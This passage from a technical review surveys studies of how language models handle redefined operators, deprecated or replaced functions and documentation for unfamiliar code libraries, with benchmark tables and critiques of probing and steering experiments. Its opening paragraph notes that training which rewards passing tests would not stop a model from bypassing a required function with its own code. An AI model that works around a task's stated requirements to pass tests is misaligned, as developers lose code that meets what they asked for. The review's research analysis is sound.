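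However, success at following redefinitions may not fully carry over to instructions to use a supplied function. A model that ignores the new value of π gives a wrong answer, so any training that rewards right answers discourages this habit. Training that rewards passing tests would not discourage a model from bypassing a supplied function, because its own code can pass the same tests.

### Old symbols under new rules

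Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, tested whether models can keep to a new meaning throughout a program, not just for the one step needed to answer a multiple-choice question about π. Their benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, gives the model a program in a simplified version of C and a complete set of formal rules for running it. The model has to work out the final value of each variable.

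In one condition, the researchers swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that + subtracts and < means "greater than". In another, they replaced the operators and keywords with symbols from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script, so that the model could learn their meanings only from the rules. The table shows the share of correct answers on 162 human-written programs with a median length of 19 lines. The researchers wrote the rules in two notations, and these figures are for the simpler one.

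| Model | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | Invented symbols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3 70B, told to write out its steps | 75% | 3% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B | 88% | 2% | 58% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

All of these except Llama-3.3 are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. For most of the 11 models in the study, exchanged meanings lowered scores far more than invented symbols did. With the more detailed rules, for example, QwQ got 86% right with invented symbols and only 7% with exchanged meanings.

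Reasoning in writing helped Llama-3.3 only under the usual meanings, where it raised the model's score from 29% to 75%. Under exchanged meanings, the model scored 4% without reasoning and 3% with it. It presumably went through the program step by step and still subtracted wherever it saw a minus sign. Some reasoning models did much better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost as well under exchanged meanings as under the usual ones.

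Its success did not extend to long programs. On machine-generated programs with a median length of nearly 800 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with the usual meanings, 49% with invented symbols and 26% with exchanged meanings. Part of the drop occurs because so many values are hard to track, which affects all three conditions. But a small chance of reverting to the usual meaning at each operator also adds up over a long program. A model that applies the new meaning correctly 99% of the time would get through 50 operators without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

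Models somewhat newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, which date from 2025, failed occasionally in one test, even on short problems. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 questions on digital logic, some of which redefined a standard operator or circuit element. They call falling back on the standard meaning "semantic override". Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro each got 90% of all questions right, and Gemini 3 Pro got 80%. On the questions with redefinitions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro each scored 85.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 71.4%.

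These percentages correspond to one or two mistakes on seven questions, so they can't support a ranking. The paper's counts also don't quite agree, since it lists eight failures for Gemini but a score of 80% implies six. The individual cases are more informative. One question defined AB, which normally means "A and B", as A + B, which means "A or B". ChatGPT and Gemini simplified the expression as though the definition weren't there. Claude followed that definition but rejected another, which described a NAND gate as behaving like an AND gate, and used the standard one instead. A developer would probably prefer Claude's kind of failure, because an objection is easier to notice than a silent return to the old meaning.

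### Rival explanations

These failures, and those of 2023, could also have causes other than habit. A model might be bad at following instructions of any kind, a long prompt might distract it, or unfamiliar names might make the task itself harder.

In terms of the odds, weak instruction-following means a small k. It plays a part, as the gap in usage between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggests, but it doesn't explain why the same model does so much better with invented symbols than with exchanged ones. A model that made little use of the rules should do at least as badly with invented symbols, because only the rules explain them. An inability to read the rules doesn't explain the failures in PLSemanticsBench either. When Thimmaiah and colleagues asked the models to match rules with plain-language descriptions, most made almost no mistakes.

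The same comparison is evidence against prompt length as the main cause. Most models did better on programs with invented symbols than on programs with exchanged meanings, even though the programs with invented symbols took more tokens (a median of 142 against 81 for the short programs).

Extra text can still lower accuracy, even when it contradicts nothing a model has learned. Thimmaiah and colleagues also ran the programs without any rules in the prompt, so the models had to rely on what they knew about C. Adding the standard rules lowered Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy from 50% to 29% when it answered directly, but only from 81% to 77% when it wrote out its steps. Most reasoning models did better with the rules. The drops make it more plausible that the longer prompt by itself lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy somewhat on the contest problems.

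*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that unfamiliar names hurt performance. It uses almost the same programs and rules as PLSemanticsBench but asks a simpler question, whether a program runs and, if not, which rule it breaks. The 2,946 programs are 491 valid ones and five faulty copies of each, with errors such as dividing by zero or using a variable that doesn't exist. The researchers tested open models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Ministral families. On the programs written by people, the median loss was 19 points when symbols exchanged meanings and 32 points when invented symbols replaced them. In PLSemanticsBench, exchanged meanings usually caused the larger loss.

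The choice of errors explains part of the reversal. Two of the five errors are a "break" or "continue" command outside a loop. Swapping the operators' meanings matters less in this task because both commands keep their names, and a model can spot a misplaced "break" without knowing what + does. In the other condition, both commands get new symbols, and models had the most trouble identifying these two errors.

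The strength of the model also matters. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, the most accurate model in the study, lost 1 and 10 points with invented symbols in the two notations, but 22 and 27 points with exchanged meanings. Ministral 3 14B showed the same pattern when it wrote out its steps, although a third strong model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, did not. Weaker models, and models that answered directly, mostly lost more with the invented symbols. Similarly, GPT-3.5 lost many points when the VisProg image library was renamed, while GPT-4 lost few. Unfamiliar names therefore seem to be a problem mainly for weaker models, while a conflict with a familiar meaning can still mislead some models that handle new symbols well.

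A familiar name can also mislead a model that hasn't seen the definition, such as an agent that never opens the file containing it. Wu and Xiao wrote questions about the vocabulary of an invented trading desk and restaurant group and left the definitions out of the prompt. GPT-6-astra answered 36.5% of the questions wrongly when the term was a common word with a special local meaning, compared with 12.7% when it was an invented word. If code works the same way, a project function with a standard-sounding name but nonstandard behavior is more likely to mislead a model than one with an unfamiliar name.

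## What happens inside the model when prompt and memory disagree

The experiments described so far examined what models write and the probabilities they assign. With an open model, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can also record the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and change them to see whether the answer changes. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) did both for knowledge conflicts, where the prompt contradicts what a model stored in its weights during training (its parametric knowledge). The small Llama 3 models it tested mostly kept using a function even when the prompt said the function was no longer available. A simple classifier could detect the conflict in the models' internal state, but the evidence that this signal affects which function a model calls is weak.

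### Taking away a function the model has just used

Each model first solved Python problems from HumanEval and a similar collection, MBPP, with no special instructions. The researchers listed the functions and operators in its solution, then posed the problem again and said that one of them had changed. If the solution used len(), they told the model either that len() was "deprecated and removed" or that new_len(), with an identical implementation, had replaced it. In a third variant, they told the model that an operator, such as +, had been removed. Some prompts attributed the change to the latest version of Python, and others to an imaginary language that resembles Python.

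Bae and colleagues call a program parametric if it still contains the old function, and conflicting if it follows the prompt's conflicting information. When the prompt names a replacement, a conflicting program uses the new function and not the old one, and programs with both or neither form separate groups. To check whether a conflicting program was correct, they made the old function raise an error, converted new_len() back to len(), and ran the tests.

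| Change announced | Model | Keeps the old function or operator | Follows the prompt | Uses both | Uses neither | Follows the prompt and passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function removed | 1B | 94.9% | 5.1% | – | – | 1.3% |
| Function removed | 3B | 84.4% | 15.6% | – | – | 11.1% |
| Function removed | 8B | 82.6% | 17.4% | – | – | 14.1% |
| Function replaced | 1B | 83.3% | 1.9% | 3.8% | 10.9% | 0% |
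| Function replaced | 3B | 75.8% | 9.4% | 3.7% | 11.1% | 4.1% |
| Function replaced | 8B | 52.2% | 25.7% | 13.8% | 8.3% | 14.1% |
| Operator removed | 1B | 94.7% | 5.3% | – | – | 0.7% |
| Operator removed | 3B | 91.9% | 8.1% | – | – | 5.0% |
| Operator removed | 8B | 89.4% | 10.6% | – | – | 6.9% |

Most of the programs that kept the old function would have worked in ordinary Python, so the models could solve the problems but didn't act on the statement. These figures may overstate how often the same models would break an ordinary mandate, because a company could plausibly ban len() from its project, while the removal of Python's + operator is not plausible.

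In tests by Bae and colleagues, the 1B and 3B models wrote correct compliant code less often when the prompt named a replacement. The 8B model wrote it 14.1% of the time with or without the named replacement, but the share of its compliant programs that passed the tests fell from 81% to 55% when one was named. The researchers suggest that the extra information may hurt, though their report that all three models wrote correct compliant code less often doesn't hold for the 8B model.

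The comparison is also uneven because a program that avoids both len() and new_len() counts as following the prompt in the first condition but as "neither" in the second. If we count every correct program that avoids the old function, naming a replacement raised the 8B model's share from 14.1% to 19.2% and the 1B model's from 1.3% to 3.2%. Only the 3B model's share fell, from 11.1% to 9.0%.

None of the programs that used both functions counted as correct, but the scoring made this almost inevitable. Such a program had to pass both in ordinary Python, where new_len() doesn't exist, and in the altered version, where len() fails.

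### Do larger models rely more on memory?

Bae and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on parametric knowledge, and their question-answering data support this. When models were given a false capital for a country in the prompt and then asked for the capital, the 1B model repeated the false answer 47.7% of the time, the 3B model 7.6% and the 8B model 0.5%. With Olympic gold medallists, whom the models presumably knew less well, the rates were 100%, 95.2% and 76.7%. In the code data, however, larger models followed the prompt more often for all three kinds of statement.

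Limited coding skill can explain at most part of why models don't follow the prompt. A model that loses len() has to find another way to count, which may take more skill, but using new_len() only requires changing a name, and the 1B model did that in just 1.9% of its programs.

Model size may also have opposite effects on different kinds of prompt text. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a word's appearance in the prompt raises its logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability. In the Cerebras-GPT family, the boost from a false statement such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" fell from 9.69 in the smallest model to 2.30 in the largest, while the boost from a random, irrelevant word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. An invented name like new_len() contradicts no stored fact, so it may behave more like the random word, though nobody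 has tested this in code.

For facts, too, reliance on memory depends on more than model size. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models and found that this reliance generally rose with size. Training after pretraining lowered it by an average of 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 family but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral 3 models. Rewording the question could change it by up to 95 points. For real API changes, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, found that larger models generally adopted the prompt's update more often, which agrees with the code results of Bae and colleagues.

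### What the probe detects

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer reads this list and adds its results to it. The list after the last layer determines the probability of each possible next token.

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers. Bae and colleagues recorded the residual stream hₗ at layer l, at the first token of the answer, and fitted this formula:

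P(y = 1 | hₗ) = σ(w · hₗ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The probe multiplies each number in hₗ by a learned weight in w, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50% and a total of 2 gives 88%. The researchers describe y as indicating whether the answer relies on memory or on the prompt.

On code prompts held back from training, the probes reached 100% accuracy in all three models, as early as layer 4 in the 3B model. This perfect score is suspicious because the labels seem to record the kind of prompt rather than the choice the model then made. The code dataset contained 234 conflicting and 234 true statements, even though the models ignored most of the conflicting ones. With such labels, a probe could succeed by detecting traces of the word "deprecated".

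*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends checking for this problem by training a second classifier on features of the prompt's text alone and crediting the probe only with how much it outperforms that classifier. Bae and colleagues report no such comparison. An earlier experiment on factual questions, *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024), avoided part of the problem by comparing only prompts that contained a conflict. The residual stream still differed depending on whether the model answered from memory or from the prompt, mainly in layers 20 to 30.

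Bae and colleagues also trained a probe on factual questions and tested it on code. The two kinds of prompt share little wording, so vocabulary is less likely to explain the probe's success. Accuracy peaked at 80.65% in layer 20 of the 8B model and was 63.1% and 72.7% in the layers on either side. Most other layers stayed close to 50%, and many scored exactly 50.00%.

A classifier that gives the same answer every time scores exactly 50% on a balanced test. The probe had probably learned a boundary that separates two groups of questions but leaves all the code prompts on one side. Those layers still contain the information, because probes trained on code detect it almost perfectly. In layer 23 of the 3B model, the transferred probe scored only 28.4%, so it did distinguish the two groups of code prompts but mostly labelled them the wrong way round.

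The researchers take the peak as a sign that a general representation of conflict begins to emerge in larger models. But 80.65% is the result for the best of 32 layers in one model, and the models ranked differently with a more flexible, non-linear probe. The 1B model then had the highest peak, 74.2%, and the 8B model reached only 65.7%.

### Steering the choice

Activation steering changes the residual stream while a model writes. Bae and colleagues averaged the stream over conflicting prompts, subtracted the average over regular prompts, and kept the part of the difference that lies along the probe's weights. They added this vector to push a model towards memory and subtracted it to push towards the prompt. The success rate is the share of answers that switched to the intended source, out of those that hadn't used it before steering.

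The abstract reports an improvement of up to 12.6% over a random baseline. In the results, however, 12.6% is the overall success rate when the 8B model wrote code under a vector derived from factual questions, and the table with this figure has no random baseline. We therefore can't tell how many answers an arbitrary disturbance of similar size would have switched. The vector succeeded in 25.0% of cases when steering towards memory but only 9.2% when steering towards the prompt. Each test used 100 conflicting prompts, so the vector made at most nine programs follow the prompt. A switched program may also not work, because when the prompt had removed a function, any program without that function counted as following the prompt, even if it was broken.

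Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, got stronger effects with a similar method. They steered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters between pairs of languages or libraries, such as the widely used NumPy and the rarer CuPy. Steering often worked even when the prompt explicitly specified the other option. Common choices were easier to induce than rare ones, as one would expect if the prior favours familiar code. Steering too strongly made the output repetitive or incomplete.

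### From a readable signal to a cause

Successful steering doesn't prove that a model normally uses the steered feature to make its choice. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, studied a feature inside Gemma 2 2B that separates unfamiliar people, places and works from familiar ones. Pushing the feature far beyond its usual range made the model decline to answer questions, but setting it to values that occur with ordinary prompts barely changed the model's behavior. A probe can show that a model contains information about a conflict, and steering can show that changing a feature affects the output. To show that the model uses the feature, researchers have to alter it within its normal range and check whether the usual behavior changes.

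When a model writes code, the internal features that are easiest to read can differ from the ones that affect its output. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) studied the attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Yan and Yao measured how well a probe could tell secure code from insecure code using each head's output, then switched the heads off one at a time and measured the change in the model's preference for secure code. The two measures were almost unrelated, with correlations no larger than 0.072. For each of five security flaws, the head with the largest effect ranked between 65th and 250th by probe accuracy.

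### Heads that favour memory or the prompt

Early work suggested a simple account of knowledge conflicts, in which separate attention heads supply the remembered answer and the prompt's answer. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) told models that the capital of France is Rome, then asked for the capital. In the later layers they found "memory heads", which retrieve Paris from what the model has learned, and "context heads", which copy Rome from the prompt. Across eight older models, disabling context heads raised the share of memory-based answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, while disabling memory heads raised the share of prompt-based answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

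An attention head's role can depend on the prompt. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) picked the four heads in Gemma 2B whose removal most favoured the prompt's answer when the false claim was a single sentence. When a coherent paragraph supported the claim, removing two of those four had the opposite effect. Removing one of these two raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 13 points with the single sentence but lowered it by 17 with the paragraph. Disabling more heads didn't reliably help. In a test that aimed to restore the memorized answer, disabling the best head raised that answer's probability from 3% to 12% and disabling the top three raised it to 24%, but disabling the top ten raised it to only 14%.

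These experiments used short factual answers. Nobody has shown that one set of heads promotes len() while another promotes get_length(). If such heads exist, their roles may also change with the wording of the prompt.

### Tracing a misleading name through code

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, studied a related conflict between what a program does and what its names or comments suggest. For example, a function named as a test for odd numbers might test for even ones. On 45 sets of short Python programs, such conflicts lowered four models' accuracy at predicting a program's output by an average of 39.7 points. Many of the wrong answers matched the misleading name or comment.

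The researchers then used activation patching. They ran a model on two versions of a program, copied the residual stream at one token and layer from the first run into the second, and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the first run's answer. A score of 1 means the copied numbers reproduced the whole difference in preference between the two runs.

The effect peaked around layer 2 at the changed word (median score 1.01), around layers 10 to 11 at a few tokens partway through the program (0.52), and around layers 23 to 26 at the last token before the answer (1.00). The first and last scores are expected, because patching the changed word in an early layer is nearly the same as changing the word, and patching the last token in a late layer nearly replaces the answer. The middle score is more informative because it shows that those few tokens carry much of the misleading information.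 The conflict here is between two parts of the prompt, but a familiar name might override a supplied function's definition through a similar mechanism.

### How far small models can stand in for current ones

None of these internal studies of code used a model with more than 8 billion parameters. Their compliance rates don't carry over to the strongest current systems, since GPT-6-astra followed 99.8% of the redefinitions in Wu and Xiao's test. The internal findings may not carry over either, because the transferred probe behaved differently in the 1B, 3B and 8B models. A probe on the first token a reasoning model writes would also miss any choice the model makes later in its reasoning.

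## Why correct documentation in the prompt is not enough

Developers often put a library's documentation in the prompt when a model has never seen the library. This helps, sometimes a great deal. But in the experiments with new libraries described first below, the models failed to solve more than 40% of tasks even when the prompt documented every function the task needed. They usually tried to use the library but left out functions, passed the wrong inputs or combined functions badly. Most of these models were small or old, and the limited evidence on stronger ones is more encouraging.

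### Two libraries the models had not learned

Zhang and colleagues wrote programming tasks for two Python libraries first released in June 2024. NdonnxEval has 169 tasks for ndonnx, the array library whose arrays don't support len(). NumbaEval has 187 tasks for numba-cuda, which runs Python code on graphics cards. Tasks need an average of 4.6 functions in NdonnxEval and 6.7 in NumbaEval. Each solution is checked by about nine tests.

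To check that the libraries were unfamiliar, the researchers gave three small models function names and asked for each function's signature, meaning the arguments it takes. The best model reproduced 0.22% of the ndonnx signatures and 7.32% of the numba-cuda ones.

Each model then attempted every task twice, once without documentation and once with oracle documentation, which gave the signature and a description of each required function. The table shows pass@1, estimated from ten programs per task.

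| Model | NumbaEval, no documentation | NumbaEval, oracle | NdonnxEval, no documentation | NdonnxEval, oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.13% | 13.10% | 15.86% | 30.36% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 10.59% | 17.97% | 20.36% | 38.05% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.88% | 44.22% | 27.99% | 48.58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 29.95% | 39.04% | 27.22% | 37.87% |

Documentation helped all four models, but none solved half of the tasks in either set. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models and found larger gains on NdonnxEval, where Qwen3-32B rose from 24.26% to 51.48% and GLM-4-Plus from 34.91% to 56.21%. But on NumbaEval, Qwen3-32B rose only from 52.94% to 53.48%, a net gain of one task out of 187.

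NumbaEval is the weaker test of documentation, because a model can solve part of it from general knowledge. Li and colleagues found that many of its tasks contain strong hints about GPU programming in the instructions and starter code. Despite its release date, numba-cuda is also not entirely new, because it grew out of the much older Numba. A small gain from documentation on NumbaEval may therefore mean that the models already knew much of what the documentation contained, and that the remaining tasks were hard for other reasons.

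### Solving a task without the required functions

Because some programs passed with standalone code that didn't use the library, Zhang and colleagues also measured library use directly in three small models: DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These are the averages:

| Measure | NdonnxEval, no documentation | NdonnxEval, oracle | NumbaEval, no documentation | NumbaEval, oracle |
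| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programs that call the library at all | 95.5% | 93.8% | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| Required functions that programs call | 21.1% | 46.9% | 26.1% | 52.6% |
| Library calls to functions that don't exist | 26.3% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 2.4% |
| Calls that don't match the function's signature | 5.1% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 2.6% |

Documentation nearly stopped the models from inventing functions. It also doubled the share of required functions they used, but only to about half. Only 6 to 7% of programs used none of the required functions. More often, a program called some and left out others.

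Some of these omissions were harmless. With oracle documentation, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 52.6% of NdonnxEval but called only 47.4% of the required functions. If coverage is averaged over programs, it would have been at least 52.6% had every correct program called all its listed functions, so some correct programs must have omitted a "required" function. The lists probably reflect one good solution to each task, and a developer who insists on the listed functions would reject some programs that passed the tests.

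### The skipped conversion and the one-argument call

Zhang and colleagues describe two failures of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B in detail. In one task, the model had to multiply every element of an array by a number. The prompt documented two functions, asarray(), which converts ordinary data into an ndonnx array, and multiply(), with a note that at least one of its inputs must be an ndonnx array. The model wrote this:

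`return ndonnx.multiply(x, gain)`

The tests supplied an ordinary array, so the program stopped with an error message nearly identical to the note. Converting the input first, with ndonnx.multiply(ndonnx.asarray(x), gain), would have satisfied the requirement. The mistake is understandable because the program's first line labels x as an "Array", which could suggest that it is already in the right form.

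In the other task, the model had to divide one array by another and insert a fallback value wherever the divisor was zero. This time it converted both inputs. It then made the one-argument where() call mentioned earlier, followed by a complete one:

`zero_denominator = ndonnx.where(y == 0)`

`quotient = ndonnx.where(zero_denominator, fallback, quotient)`

The program crashed at the first line, which lacks the two values to choose between. Zhang and colleagues say the model misread the signature, but the next line uses all three arguments correctly. The faulty line looks more like a habit carried over from NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, whose own where() also accepts a condition alone and returns the positions where the condition holds. If so, the prior can interfere even after a model has chosen the right function. The program that called len() on an ndonnx array also seems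 to carry over NumPy habits, because it called ndonnx.average(), which doesn't exist, although NumPy has an average().

The skipped conversion is probably more typical of the crashes than the missing arguments. With oracle documentation, 68% of the three small models' NumbaEval programs stopped with an error, but only about 5% of their library calls used an invented name or broke a signature. If each program made five library calls, each with an independent 5% chance of such a mistake, about 23% of programs would contain at least one. On that estimate, most crashes must have other causes, such as a call with the right number of arguments but the wrong kind of data, or a mistake outside the library calls.

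Programs can also fail even when every individual call works. Li and colleagues describe one that had to rescale each row of a table to run from 0 to 1. It used the right functions, but one of them returned a single value per row in a layout that didn't line up with the data in the next step. Another program had to give each row a particular mean but used the row's sum instead. Both mistakes were in how the program was put together, and better descriptions of individual functions would probably not have prevented them.

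### When more documentation makes things worse

Zhang and colleagues added the source code of every required function to the oracle prompt, which could supply details missing from the descriptions. This made little difference on NdonnxEval. On NumbaEval, accuracy fell from 24.97% to 5.08% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and from 13.10% to 5.13% for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers don't explain the drop. Long, low-level source code may have distracted models of this size, but the researchers didn't test the effects of length and content separately.

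In practice, a search tool has to choose the documentation, and it may miss the functions the model needs. The three search methods that Zhang and colleagues tried found only 19 to 23% of the functions needed in NdonnxEval and 4 to 10% of those in NumbaEval. Irrelevant documentation also led models to use a library where they shouldn't, so models don't always favour their habitual code over what is in the prompt. When a simple search added numba-cuda functions to ordinary HumanEval problems, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's accuracy dropped from 85.43% to 58.96%. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a program for the graphics card to check whether all the keys in a dictionary were in the same letter case.

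*NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect with 856 functions from 21 libraries. Models did worse when a search tool supplied the documentation than when the prompt contained only the target function's documentation, even if the search had found that function. Training a model on some functions also helped it with others, but mainly when the prompt documented the new ones. This supports treating knowledge of a function and the ability to apply that knowledge as separate, since the training improved the ability without supplying facts about the new functions.

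### Real updates to familiar libraries

In the oracle experiments, the models knew little about the libraries they had to use. Ashik and colleagues tested the opposite case, where a model knows a library well but the library has since changed. They collected 270 updates, all released after December 2023, to eight popular Python libraries. In 45 cases, the library had deprecated a function and recommended a replacement. Deprecation means the maintainers advise against using the function and may remove it. Another 128 changed an existing function, for example by renaming a parameter, and 97 added a new one.

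The researchers asked 11 models to write a short program demonstrating each update. The prompt contained either a brief notice of the change or the notice plus the full documentation. They then calculated two rates:

adoption rate = programs that use at least part of the update / all programs

executable rate = programs that run without an error / programs that use at least part of the update

GPT-5 mini labeled whether each program adopted the change, and its labels matched human labels for 91.4% of 1,000 programs. The researchers measured the executable rate by running each adopting program with the library version that introduced the change.

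| Prompt | Adoption rate | Executable rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice only | 74.64% | 42.55% |
| Notice and documentation | 92.87% | 66.36% |

The second rate covers only programs that adopted the update, so multiplying the two rates gives the share of all programs that adopted it and ran. That share is about a third with the notice and about 60% with documentation. The programs only had to run without an error, which is a weaker standard than passing tests because nobody checked whether their output was right.

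When the models had only the notice, they ignored the update in a quarter of the programs, although their only task was to demonstrate it. With documentation, models adopted changes to existing functions least often (87.14%), and only 58.19% of the programs that adopted them ran, also the lowest rate. Deprecations were easier, perhaps because many recommended replacements were functions the models already knew.

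Documentation didn't always help. For changes to existing functions, the number of programs that ran and adopted the update fell from 94 to 87 for GPT-4o mini, and from 44 to 17 for CodeLlama 13B, when the models had the documentation as well as the notice.

### Which failures were most common

Ashik and colleagues also sorted the failures that remained under their best prompt, which included documentation and told the models to reason and check their work. They report shares of two groups, the 195 programs that didn't adopt the update and the 781 that adopted it but didn't run. The last column below restates them as shares of all 2,970 programs that 11 models wrote for 270 updates.

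| Failure | Reported share | Share of all programs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission: ignored the update | 42.1% of 195 that didn't adopt it | 2.8% |
| Used only the old function | 16.4% of 195 that didn't adopt it | 1.1% |
| Used wrong parameters | 26.6% of 781 that adopted it but crashed | 7.0% |
| Made a false assumption about what the function does | 16% of 781 that adopted it but crashed | 4.2% |
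| Contained an error unrelated to the update | 47.9% of 781 that adopted it but crashed | 12.6% |

Omission has a larger reported share than wrong parameters but accounts for fewer than half as many programs. Once the models had documentation and a prompt to check their work, using the new function incorrectly was a bigger problem than not trying it. Nearly half of the crashes were unrelated to the update, so the executable rate also reflects how well these models write Python in general.

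The categories are approximate. GPT-5 mini assigned them, and its labels matched human labels in 45 of 50 cases. Another 12.3% of the 195 programs used both the old and the new function, which seems to count as partial adoption under the researchers' definition.

In one omission, GPT-4o mini had to demonstrate numpy.unique_values(), which NumPy added in 2024. It wrote this line instead:

`unique_values = np.unique(array)`

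The code uses the new function's name only as a variable name and calls the older np.unique() instead. It runs without an error and finds the unique values. In another case, GPT-4o mini called the right function for computing an integral, scipy.integrate.cubature(), but set the method to "genz-malek". Ashik and colleagues describe this method as invented, but it is one letter away from SciPy's real option, "genz-malik", so the error looks more like a slip in copying than a return to an old habit.

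### Three causes behind one failed task

A developer who knows only that a model failed to use a library, or sees only a single score, can't tell whether the model bypassed the library, used an outdated version or called the current version incorrectly.

| Cause | Example | What happens when the program runs | How to recognize it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bypass | np.unique() in place of the required np.unique_values() | It usually works | The program never calls the required function |
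| Outdated version | torch.lstsq() in place of torch.linalg.lstsq() | It works with old releases but may give a warning or crash with new ones | The function or its parameters match an earlier release |
| Incorrect use | ndonnx.where(y == 0) | It often crashes, but may give a wrong answer | The program calls the right function in a way that conflicts with its documentation |

Documentation helps with some of these causes more than others. It can supply a current name or signature that the model lacks, but a model that bypasses the function may have processed the documentation without using it. The causes can also overlap. For example, the program that skipped the required asarray() call used another function incorrectly as a result.

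Outdated calls were a known problem before these experiments. In *How and Why LLMs Use Deprecated APIs in Code Completion?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) took 28,125 functions from public projects, cut each one off just before a call to a deprecated function or its replacement, and had seven models write the next line. Only 10 to 31% of completions called either the deprecated function or its replacement, and of those, 25 to 38% called the deprecated one.

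The models' choice of function varied greatly with the surrounding code. They chose the deprecated function in 70 to 90% of cases when the original code had used it, but in only 9 to 18% when the original had used the replacement. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 85.7% and 17.8%, so the odds of a deprecated call were about 28 times as high in the outdated code. The earlier lines may not account for the whole gap, because older and newer code also differ in other ways.

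The prompts in that test contained no documentation, so the models could rely only on their training and the code above the missing line. Wang and colleagues then added a comment with the replacement's name and an instruction to use it. This corrected between 25.7% and 97.2% of the deprecated calls they retested, depending on the model. All seven models are now obsolete, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

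### Unfamiliar scientific libraries

A task built around an unfamiliar library can also fail because of a familiar one. In *GPT-4.1 Sets the Standard in Automated Experiment Design Using Novel Python Libraries*, Fachada, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models from 2024 and 2025 two research tasks, with the documentation of a little-known library in each prompt. One task was to analyse conversations with ParShift. The other was to generate groups of data points with pyclugen, then try to recover them with the well-known scikit-learn. Each model attempted each task six times.

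GPT-4.1 succeeded every time, and Grok 3 failed only once. Nine models never succeeded at either task. Across all the models, 30 of 102 attempts at each task gave correct results and 59 crashed, but the crashes had different sources:

| Source of the crash | ParShift task | pyclugen task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The little-known library | 52 | 7 |
| A well-known library | 0 | 46 |
| Basic Python or reasoning | 7 | 6 |

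In the pyclugen task, seven models tried to import the GaussianMixture tool from the wrong part of scikit-learn. The prompt had no documentation for scikit-learn, and the models apparently relied on a faulty memory of it. A failed import stops a program before the rest of it runs, so these programs may also have contained undetected pyclugen mistakes.

In the ParShift task, many programs tried to read data fields that don't exist. Fachada and colleagues partly blame ParShift's documentation, which they had found hard to follow themselves when writing the prompt. Accurate documentation can still leave out what a caller needs to know, such as the exact structure of a result.

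GPT-4.1's perfect record suggests that good documentation can be enough for a strong model, but the record covers only two tasks. A model with a 78% chance of success on each attempt would still succeed in all 12 about one time in 20. Both libraries had also been public since 2023, so the models may have seen them in training.

### The evidence on 2026 models

There appear to be no published results from an oracle test like Zhang and colleagues' on the strongest models of 2026. This is partly because these studies need unfamiliar libraries, which have to be newer than a model's training data, and testing older models is an easy way to ensure this. Ashik and colleagues, for example, required models whose knowledge ended before December 2023. *NovelAPIBench*'s method could help, because it builds tasks around the gaps in a given model's knowledge and researchers can rerun it as models change.

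The closest result for a leading 2026 model comes from Google. Schmid and McDonald (2026), in *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills*, explain that Gemini models don't know about changes to Google's SDKs (software development kits, the libraries through which programs use its services) made after the models were trained. Google therefore wrote a "skill", a package of current guidance and sample code that a coding agent can load. The skill raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's success rate on 117 coding tasks from 28.2% to 96.6%, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*.

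That gain is far larger than any in the oracle experiments, but the test was easier in one respect. It failed programs for using a deprecated SDK, so it mainly measured whether the model had switched to the current version. The agent could also fetch more documentation while it worked. The result is good evidence that current guidance can nearly eliminate outdated calls by a strong model, but it doesn't show how often such a model would correctly combine six or seven unfamiliar functions, as NumbaEval's tasks require.

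## Which requirements models break: those that oppose their defaults

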